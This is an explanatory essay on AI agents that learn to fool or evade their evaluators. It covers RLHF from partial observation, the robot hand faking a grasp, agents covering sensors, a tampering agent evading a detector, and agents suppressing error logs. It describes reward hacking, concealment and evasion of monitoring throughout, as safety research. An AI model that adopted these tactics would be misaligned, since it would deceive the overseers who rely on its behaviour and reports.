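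The game's data already records whether a player dived, so the programmers had to use chance to make the referee fallible, as in the 2D server. The code sets chanceOfSchwalbeSuccess to 0.7. If this is the chance of fooling the referee, as its name implies, then the chance of detection, p, is 0.3, and diving benefits a player on average whenever the penalty for a detected dive is less than about 2.3 times the gain from a successful one. But a programmer put the dive into the game and labelled it, so we would learn much less from an agent choosing to dive than from one discovering diving through training.

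To test whether agents can discover diving, researchers would need players with bodies that can fall and a referee that judges from less than the full state, such as one camera view. The referee would have to award some free kicks for falls that no foul caused, not just miss real fouls as the 2D server's referee does. The agent would also have to benefit from winning a free kick. Training could then build on accidental falls, since humanoid agents fall often while learning to walk, and some of these falls would happen beside an opponent.

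The simulator would record the contact forces without passing them to the referee. Researchers could then count the free kicks that players won by falling without significant contact, and calculate the evaluation error. They would also need to train a comparison group under a referee that reads the contact forces. If players in both groups fell beside opponents equally often, the falls would probably be due to clumsiness. If players under the camera referee fell more often, and mostly where it could mistake a fall for a foul, that would be good evidence that they had learned to dive.

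Varying the loss from a failed dive would also test the break-even rule. The referees in David and colleagues' matches awarded a free kick for about one dive in three. Against such a referee, dives should spread if a free kick is worth more than twice the loss from a failed dive, and die out if it is worth less.

### Referees that work from video

*SoccerRef-Agents* (Meng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a referee of the kind such an experiment would need. One AI model watches a clip, describes it in words and suggests a verdict. Others use the description to look up the laws of the game and similar cases from a collection of 184 past incidents, and another summarises the importance of the match. A final model, the "chief referee", decides from these texts and the suggested verdict. Its decision therefore rests on incomplete information, because the camera misses some of the incident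 and the description leaves out some of what the camera recorded.

Meng and colleagues tested the system on 600 broadcast clips of controversial incidents. It had to choose between no offence, an offence without a card, a yellow card and a red card, and was right 40.2% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 37.7%, so the system judged only 15 more clips correctly. Without the component that looks up the laws, the system did slightly better, at 42.5%. On written questions from referee exams it scored 79.6%. Some of those questions had fewer than four options, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the system seems to be much worse at judging incidents from video than at answering questions about the rules. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

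In one example, the first model reported that the frames did not clearly show contact, and the chief referee correctly ruled that there was no offence. A referee that consistently ruled this way would be hard to fool with a dive, which depends on the referee inferring contact that it didn't see. But it would also let off a player whose body hid a real foul from the camera. A referee that inferred hidden contact more readily would reduce that problem but make diving more rewarding.

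An earlier system, *VARS* (2023), gives its two most likely verdicts with a confidence score for each. In one example it correctly identified a foul, but its verdict on whether the foul deserved a yellow card was uncertain. Such a score would be useful to a human official but risky as a training reward. An agent would earn slightly more whenever its fall looked more like a trip, so it could gradually improve its dives long before any of them was convincing enough to win a free kick.

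Both systems judged recordings of human players, who may have been trying to fool the officials on the pitch but had no reason to fool the software. An agent trained on the software's decisions would, like Geng and colleagues' kicker, have an incentive to create situations in which the prediction is wrong. Accuracy on human matches would therefore probably overstate how well the software would judge such an agent.

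## The first learning agents that fooled or avoided their evaluators, 2017 to 2020

An agent that learned to dive would have to train under a referee with a limited view. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built a training system with such a referee, not to study diving but to train agents on tasks that were hard to score with a formula, such as a backflip. People judged short videos of the agent's attempts, and on one task a simulated robot hand learned to fool the judges.

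### Learning from pairs of clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes a method in which the agent begins by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equally good, or say they can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. As the agent trains on the reward model's scores, its behaviour changes, and the person compares clips of the new behaviour.

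The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes choose wrongly even when one clip is much better.

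The reward model saves a lot of human time. On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The reward model therefore scored nearly all of the agent's behaviour without a person looking at it.

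That makes the model's mistakes important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training deals with this kind of error, because the person sees the new behaviour and can mark it down, provided they can tell what is wrong with it.

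### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to grasp a ball. *AI Deception* points out that the robot's hand never touched it. The robot held its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp on video, and the people comparing the clips approved.

A single camera doesn't record depth, so a hand some distance in front of a ball can look almost the same as a hand around it. This let the hand appear to grasp the ball without holding it.

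The agent could learn this without any concept of a camera or a viewer. Early in training the hand moves at random, and in some clips it overlaps the ball on the screen. These clips look more like a grasp than the others, so the person prefers them. The reward model learns to score such positions highly, and training makes the agent move the hand there more often. The person then compares clips in which the hand is already close to the right place on the screen and prefers the most convincing overlaps, so the illusion improves a little each round. A real grasp would look and score about as well, but the agent is less likely to reach one by accident because the fingers have to close around the ball. *AI Deception* accordingly attributes the behaviour to the structure of the training and not to any awareness of the evaluator.

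Other parts of the method would not have caught the trick. In Christiano and colleagues' design, the reward model receives the agent's observations and actions, which may include the exact position of the hand. But it learns what to reward from people who can't see the gap, so more precise inputs would only help it predict their mistake. People can mark two clips as incomparable if they feel unsure, but someone who has been fooled has no reason to do so. The system also trains several reward models and shows people the pairs of clips on which the models disagree most. If all the models have learned the same mistake, they agree on the pairs it affects, so people are less likely to see those pairs again.

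OpenAI responded by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. It reports that this solved the particular problem, but gives no figures for how often the hand faked a grasp before or after the change. The lines removed one ambiguity after somebody had noticed it. The agent still trained on how its behaviour looked, so a grip too weak to lift the ball might have scored as well as a firm one. OpenAI acknowledged that the algorithm does only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

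The case became a standard example. DeepMind (2020) used it to show that human feedback can produce a faulty reward model. But it is a single anecdote, published as a short animation with a description, and it doesn't establish how common such behaviour is.

A case from the same year involved no human evaluator. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell it in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. CycleGAN, an image-translation system, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then rebuild the photographs from the maps. One test checked that the maps looked like real maps, and another that the rebuilt photographs matched the originals. A plain map has too little detail to rebuild a photograph, so the network learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to notice. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in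 the rebuilt photograph although the map showed only flat grey there. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection that failures of this general kind persist in today's large models, and that the models' greater abilities can make the failures worse.

### A supervisor who is sometimes away

The people judging the robot hand always watched from the same place. An agent may also face an evaluator who is present only some of the time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small test of this, the "absent supervisor" environment, in which an agent moves one square at a time across a grid.

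The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The short path crosses a yellow tile, and the long path goes around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and only then does the agent lose 30 points for stepping on the tile. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present. A separate performance score, which the agent never receives, applies the 30-point penalty in every episode where the agent steps on the tile. This hidden score is the true return, and the ordinary reward is the observed return.

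*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the scores. The long route takes nine steps and earns an observed score and a true score of 41 points each. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns an observed score of 47 but a true score of 17. The average returns across episodes with and without a supervisor are as follows.

| Policy | Observed return | True return |
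|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |

An agent trained on the observed return should therefore behave well only under supervision. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

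The designers had expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for avoiding it. These agents followed an incentive that the designers had written into the reward, whereas the robot hand found a weakness that its designers had overlooked. The environment is more useful for testing remedies, because the hidden score shows exactly how much a remedy recovers.

The break-even rule suggests hiding from the agent whether the supervisor is present. The shortcut would then earn 47 − 30p on average, where p is the probability of supervision, and this is less than 41 whenever p is above 0.2. A hidden supervisor could therefore deter the agent by being there in slightly more than one episode in five, whereas a visible one fails to deter it despite being there in half. Leike and colleagues propose randomised inspections for this reason, and compare them to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's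 design for a prison in which inmates always feel watched. They also suggest penalising an agent directly for letting its actions depend on whether the supervisor is present.

Another remedy is to stop treating the supervisor's absence as approval. In the original environment, an unsupervised step on the yellow tile brings no penalty, so training treats the step as harmless. *Parenting* (2019) describes a method in which actions that no supervisor sees produce no training signal. Its agent learned from 50 queries with the supervisor present, in a version where stepping on the tile lost 10 points. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent still followed the best policy in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other four it ran into a wall. It had never trained without a supervisor, so it had no chance to learn that the shortcut earns more reward. The result depends on the scene looking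 much the same after the supervisor leaves, as it does in a small grid.

Leike and colleagues also tested an environment where the agent could interfere with the observations that determined its reward. The agent had to water tomato plants, and it was rewarded for the number of plants that looked watered in its own observations. One tile held a bucket that the agent could put over its head, which made every plant look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. This is a simple form of sensor blocking, because the bucket covered the sensor that the evaluator relied on. Leike and colleagues mention an earlier puzzle by Stuart Armstrong in which the supervisor sees only part of the grid and the agent can block the view. This idea appeared again in the Camera Dropbox experiments of 2025.

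Researchers still use these grids. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies them to agents built on language models, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* adds versions written as office tasks, such as a database migration and a compliance review.

### An opponent who chooses some of the evidence

The evaluators of the robot hand saw only what the agent put in front of the camera. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the evaluator a second source of evidence, an opponent who gains by exposing a false claim. In this zero-sum game, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave more true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

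An experiment tested the idea with handwritten digits. Both players see the whole image, and the judge, a neural network, sees none of it at the start. One player must argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total. A player can choose which pixel to reveal but can't alter the pixel itself. The judge then compares how well the revealed pixels fit the two claimed digits.

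Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When the two opponents chose the pixels, the correct side won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

These figures need some care because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but between two in the debate. To compensate, Irving and colleagues had the liar try all nine wrong digits on every image, and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any of the nine lies succeeded. They also ran a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The judge then chose among all ten digits, as it had with random pixels, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest player won 74.4% of these games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The fairest estimate of what opposition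 alone added is therefore 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Making the liar name a digit in advance added about as much again with six pixels, and more than twice as much with four.

The judge in these games did better than with random pixels, even though half of the pixels it saw came from a player trying to mislead it. Suppose the digit is a 5 and the liar says it is a 3, revealing ink from strokes that the two digits share. If the judge saw only those pixels, it might well believe the lie. But the honest player can reveal ink where a 3 has none, and a liar who has already named the 3 can't respond by switching to a 6. Similarly, an opponent with a second camera could have shown OpenAI's evaluators the gap between the hand and the ball.

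The liar did best when it claimed that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule of their game, which let players reveal inked pixels but not blank ones. The most direct way to refute an 8 is to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rule forbade. A referee has the same difficulty with a dive, where the decisive evidence is that no contact took place, and an opponent can help only if the rules let it show that something is missing.

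No player learned anything in this experiment. Before each move, a search program tried out thousands of continuations with full access to the judge, which approximates what two very well trained players would do. The result therefore supports the claim that honesty is the stronger strategy in this game, but doesn't show that agents would learn it through training. Irving and colleagues also had people play a version in which they argued in words about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They report that lying was extremely difficult for players who knew the game, but the trials were informal.

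The argument for larger questions is mathematical. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask her for the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half, and so on. After about 20 divisions, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge reaches the right verdict after looking at a tiny part of the problem, provided that Bob pointed to a false half every time.

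That condition is hard to meet. The proof in *AI safety via debate* assumes players with unlimited computing power, but a real opponent may be unable to find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) improved on this with protocols in which the player arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. Researchers must still find such a protocol for the problem at hand. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems take the form of a two-player contest. Debate also requires evidence that the players can't falsify. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never revealed.

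### Asking about an action the agent does not take

Players in the debate game cannot change a pixel, and in most reinforcement learning experiments the agent cannot change its score, because the score reaches it through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world without such a channel. The training algorithm reads the score from the distance, along one axis, between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push the blocks or pick them up and carry them. Even if the evaluator's judgement is correct, the agent can change the record of it.

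Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent on the main task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the evaluator's true feedback by more than 10.

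An agent trained in the ordinary way went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. It tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged 1.0 point. An agent whose rewards came through a secure channel averaged 14.8 points and moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since it gained nothing by doing so.

An obvious remedy is to detect and punish tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, deducted points according to its estimate, and ended the episode when the estimate passed 50%. The detector missed no tampering by an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. An agent that trained against it eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. The detector's high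 accuracy on existing behaviour was a poor guide to how well it would work as part of the reward, a problem that recurs with the monitors of 2025 and 2026.

In their own solution, an overseer gives each action a score, called approval, based on the consequences the overseer expects, rather than rewarding results after they occur. Since approval already takes the future into account, the agent picks the action with the highest approval at each step and doesn't plan ahead for later rewards. It therefore has no incentive to walk over to the blocks in order to tamper later. But if the blocks are already beside it, moving them can still raise the score for that same action.

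Decoupled approval removes this remaining incentive. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training uses the overseer's answer only to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer scores at 1, or tamper, which the overseer scores at 0. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever score the blocks show. If the agent asks about the action it takes, working brings 1 and tampering brings 10, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks about a separately drawn action, and tampers half the time, half of its questions about working arrive while it is tampering, so the answers average 1 + 5 = 6. The answers about tampering average 0 + 5 = 5. Tampering has raised both averages by 5, so working is still ahead by 1. In the same way, an evaluation error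 of equal size for every policy leaves their ranking unchanged.

If the overseer's approval of the queried action k in state s is δ(s, k), the agent receives δ(s, k) + c, where the corruption c depends on the action taken and not on k. Uesato and colleagues proved that c cancels out of the average training update for policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the policy's probabilities directly. They have a similar result for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, and they tested both methods.

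| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

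Decoupling reduced tampering with both methods, and with policy gradients it lowered the rate to that of the agent with a secure channel. But most of the improvement came from not planning ahead and from using approval instead of ordinary rewards. Uesato and colleagues warn that this part of the result depends on the task. Here the blocks were mostly out of the agent's way, and an agent that had to pass them constantly would have more opportunities to tamper. Five years later, researchers returned to short planning horizons in the Camera Dropbox experiments.

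The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. One is that tampering changes the scores of all queries equally. But an action could raise only its own score, for example by persuading the overseer that the action is good. If tampering in the example added 10 only to answers about tampering, an agent that tampered half the time would receive average scores of 5 for tampering and 1 for working, and would learn to tamper more. If it tampered only 5% of the time, the averages would be 0.5 and 1, and it would learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still succeed when such actions are rare enough, but did not prove it.

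The other assumption is that the overseer's approval is accurate. In the experiments, approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and was available throughout roughly 100 million steps. A human overseer could give approval for only a tiny fraction of those steps. The human would also have to work out what would have happened if the agent had taken a given action, which is harder than judging what did happen. Decoupling protects the overseer's answer from the agent's actions, but it can't correct a wrong answer. An overseer who believed that a hand in front of a ball was holding it would approve of moving the hand there, and the agent would learn to do so.

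## The 2024 theory of feedback from partial observation

The people who judged OpenAI's robot hand rewarded the wrong behaviour because they misinterpreted a video. Lang and colleagues modelled this kind of mistake mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that grew out of Christiano and colleagues' work. They asked what an agent learns if training goes perfectly, with unlimited comparisons and an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring policy. Any remaining fault then comes from what the evaluator couldn't see.

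### From what happened to what the evaluator credits

In the model, an attempt is a sequence of states, s, such as the positions of all the players and the ball from the start of a move to its end. Its true return is G(s). The agent sees the states themselves, but the evaluator sees only O(s), where the observation function O turns each state into whatever reaches the evaluator. Different attempts can produce the same observation, as a trip and a good dive do. The evaluator therefore forms a belief B, which gives each possible attempt a probability in the light of the observation, and credits the average return under that belief:

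G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible attempts s′. As before, J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over the attempts that a policy produces.

Lang and colleagues assume that people's choices between attempts follow the formula given earlier for pairs of clips, with credited returns in place of true ones. With enough comparisons, a learner can infer G_obs from how often people prefer one attempt to another, except for a constant added to every attempt. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Standard RLHF doesn't account for what the evaluator missed, so it treats G_obs as the true return and selects the policy with the highest J_obs. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model, does the same.

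This result requires a deterministic observation function, meaning that the same state always looks the same to the evaluator. The model also leaves out agents that describe their own work to the evaluator, because its observations depend only on the state. For example, it doesn't cover an agent that manages someone's savings and falsely reports a profit.

### Two faults

Lang and colleagues split the evaluation error into two parts. The overestimation error of an attempt, E⁺, is G_obs − G if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error, E⁻, is G − G_obs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A single attempt can have only one of these errors, but a policy can have both, because the evaluator may overrate some of its attempts and underrate others. Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of E⁺ and E⁻ over a policy's attempts.

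Both faults are defined by comparison with a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its Ē⁺ and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's.
- It shows overjustification if its Ē⁻ and its J are both lower.

In overjustification, the agent gives up some performance on its task so that the evaluator underrates it less. This is the less intuitive fault, since the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

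A footballer could do something similar. Suppose a player is fouled, and a prompt free kick is worth 1. The referee is unsure about the fall and credits the free kick with only 0.2. The player could instead stay down until the physiotherapist shows the referee a bruise, which removes all doubt but wastes time worth 0.3. The delay lowers the true return from 1 to 0.7 but raises the observed return from 0.2 to 0.7, so an agent trained on the referee's credit would learn to stay down.

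### The theorem

Let π* be a policy that maximizes J but not J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J. Lang and colleagues proved that, if observations are deterministic, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For every attempt, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J.

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up by the same amount, so Ē⁺ must rise or Ē⁻ must fall. If Ē⁺ rises, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because J_obs has risen. If Ē⁻ falls, it shows overjustification, because J has fallen.

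The theorem therefore classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how severe they are. If one policy is best by both measures, partial observation does no harm, even if the evaluator misjudges every attempt. Lang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the evaluator overrates the truly best policy, and cases in which training selects a poor policy that the evaluator underrates. An evaluator's error on one policy therefore doesn't reliably show whether training has gone wrong.

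### A dive in numbers

An invented example shows how deceptive inflation depends on the evaluator's belief. A forward near the penalty area can play on, which is worth 0.3, or dive. A dive is truly worth −1, but to the referee it looks exactly like a fall caused by a foul, which would be worth 1. If the referee believes with probability b that such a fall is genuine, the dive is credited with

b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1.

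This exceeds 0.3 when b exceeds 0.65. With b = 0.94, roughly the share of falls that were genuine in David and colleagues' matches, the referee credits a dive with 0.88 and overestimates it by 1.88. Training on the referee's credit would replace playing on with diving. J_obs would rise by 0.58 and J would fall by 1.3. The sizes of these changes add up to 1.88, the increase in Ē⁺, as the proof requires.

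The referee's belief was accurate for the players it was based on, but training changes how the player behaves. Suppose there are 44 genuine falls for every 3 dives at first, which makes b about 0.94. As the agent learns, it dives more often. Once there are 24 dives for every 44 genuine falls, fewer than 65% of falls are genuine. A referee who had kept track would then credit each fall with slightly less than 0.3, and diving would no longer beat playing on. A referee who kept b at 0.94 would still credit each fall with 0.88 when nine in ten were dives, so nothing would stop the agent from diving more. A reward model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged has this weakness, because it reproduces people's judgements of earlier behaviour.

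Lang and colleagues also considered the opposite extreme, an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and who updates beliefs perfectly. For this evaluator, J_obs equals J. A referee who knew that the forward always dives would set b to 0 and credit each dive with −1. The evaluator wouldn't need to watch, since the policy alone determines the average return. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that a fallible referee needs some independent way to find out how often the agent dives, such as replays of a sample of falls. Keeping b up to date also has a drawback, because a player who really was fouled is credited with 0.3 instead of 1 when b = 0.65.

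### Hiding errors and proving success

Lang and colleagues worked through two examples in which an agent installs software and an evaluator reads the log. In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages, in which case a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts a further r. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure and the remaining probability to no attempt.

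If CUDA installs successfully half the time and r is 1, the returns are as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Observed return, p_hide = 0.5 | Observed return, p_hide = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

An evaluator who is 50% suspicious therefore trains the agent to suppress errors, while one who is 90% suspicious trains it to log normally. Compared with an open failure, a hidden one gains 5 if the evaluator assumes that the agent never tried, and loses r if the evaluator suspects the truth. The gain and loss balance at p_hide = 5/(5 + r), or about 0.83 here, which is the same break-even rule as before with suspicion in place of detection.

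More suspicion doesn't always help, however. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, since stopping is worth 1 and trying CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But at p_hide = 0.9 the evaluator values stopping at −4.4, because the log looks the same as it would after a hidden failure. The result is overjustification, in which the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lower suspicion doesn't help either, because the agent then tries CUDA with errors suppressed. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no value of p_hide leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

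In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as not trying. Verbose logging shows the success but clutters the log, which lowers the value of the success by r. If leaving NumPy out is worth 0, a quiet success is worth 5 and a failure −1. With an even chance of success and r = 1, a quiet attempt is worth 2 on average and a verbose one 1.5.

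The quiet attempt is best, but RLHF never selects it because skipping NumPy earns the same credit as a quiet success without the risk of an error appearing in the log. If the evaluator assigns probability p_default to success when the log is silent, skipping earns 5 × p_default. An agent seeking credit should therefore skip NumPy when p_default is above 0.3 and use verbose logging when it is below.

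Lang and colleagues tested these predictions by training reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices and computing the best policy for each model. They varied the evaluator's belief and the size of r. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy example matched the theory except in four cases, where the agent used verbose logging although the theory predicted skipping. Because the researchers set the evaluator's beliefs themselves, the results confirm the mathematics but don't show what real people assume when they read a silent log.

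The same incentives can apply to luck. In another of the paper's examples, an agent gives up reward to hide that an attempt started badly, although it had no control over the start. With different rewards, the agent benefits from revealing that an attempt started well.

### A learner that knows the blind spot

Standard RLHF goes wrong by treating the evaluator's verdict as a judgment of what happened, when it was a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. A learner given B could correct this by looking for a return function that produces the evaluator's choices when averaged under B. Lang and colleagues compared this learner with the standard one in four cases where the standard one fails.

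| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Standard learner | Informed learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that a failure was hidden | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that a failure was hidden | Tries CUDA openly | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly (best) |

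The informed learner found the best policy in three of the four cases, but Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second CUDA case to luck. In both CUDA cases, the evaluator's choices don't contain enough information to determine the return, even for a learner that knows B exactly.

A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, a learner could add 100 to the value of a success with errors suppressed, subtract 100 from the value of a success with normal logging, and still predict every choice correctly. An agent trained on the altered values would suppress errors. More comparisons wouldn't help, because they would all fit both the original and the altered values.

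Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes to the return function that average to zero under B for every observation and that could also result from giving each state its own reward. (In linear algebra terms, it is the intersection of the kernel of B with the image of Γ, the map from rewards to returns.) The condition about states removes the ambiguity in the NumPy example. The learner can work out the value of skipping NumPy from attempts that the evaluator sees clearly. From the comparisons, the learner also gets the average of this value and the value of a quiet success, so it can work out the value of a quiet success.

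When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief leads to only a small error in the return. Knowing what the evaluator cannot see may not help at all if ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues constructed a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

Evaluators can't always solve the problem by answering differently, either. Suppose an agent has three actions. The best one usually looks the same as a worse one, but occasionally produces the outcome of the third. If the evaluator favours the appearance that the first two share, training selects the worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator favours the third outcome, training selects the third action. No consistent preference leads to the best action, so the evaluator has to see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining easily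 obtained partial observations with some full ones that are harder to obtain, or finding ways to question the agent about what it did.

### Modelling what a person notices

The informed learner needed a probability for every sequence of states that could have produced each log. People don't think about long tasks that way, and specifying such beliefs for open-ended work looks impractical. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replaced the sequences with features, which are properties people care about, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. In their model, each feature has a value to the evaluator. The true return is the sum of the values of the features an attempt has, and the evaluator's score is the sum of the values of the features the evaluator believes it has.

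One example in the 2024 theory is an evaluator who reviews code and misses a vulnerability in a working program. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a learner might even conclude that they are good. If the evaluator spots a vulnerability in another program, the scores can contain that information.

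Suppose the evaluator gives 2 points to the working program with the unnoticed vulnerability, and −3 to a similar program whose vulnerability is obvious. A learner that knows what the evaluator noticed in each program can conclude that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct the first score to −3, although the evaluator never found the fault in that program. A referee could likewise miss many dives and still teach a learner how bad diving is, as long as the referee recognises some of them and the learner knows which. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that really occurs can be made by adding and subtracting the combinations that the evaluator believes occurred, across all observations.

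Knowing what the evaluator doesn't care about can also remove ambiguity. In an example based on the robot hand, a hand and a button each occupy a square of a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid from the side, without depth. Pressing the button is good only if the hand is over it. The learner can recover this rule from the evaluator's scores if it knows that only presses matter and that turning or mirroring the scene makes no difference. If it didn't know about turning and mirroring, it could reward a press in one position and penalise it in the mirror image without contradicting the scores.

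A learner would still need to know what the evaluator noticed. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model of the evaluator can replace an exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from a large AI model, whose internal activity often encodes concepts that people use.

One version of the AI model would process only what the evaluator saw and, ideally, overlook what the evaluator overlooked. Engineers would fit a simple formula that predicts the evaluator's scores from this version's internal activity, then apply it to a version that processes the full record. If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, both versions can be the same AI model with different inputs. The design of the robot hand's reward model did not limit its training inputs to what the evaluator saw.

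If the evaluator also lacks expertise, the AI model has to imitate the gaps in a person's understanding. Lang and Forré suggest instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. They did not test their proposal, and they describe this part as the most speculative. An AI model told to imitate a person may write as that person would while its internal activity still represents the fault. The formula would then attach the evaluator's approval to the fault.

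### When a helpful assistant hides things

In all these examples, the agent gains from the evaluator's mistakes. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that wanted exactly what a person wants would ever limit what that person sees. They modeled this as an assistance game, in which the human and the assistant receive the same reward but only the human knows what is being rewarded. An action interferes with observation if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

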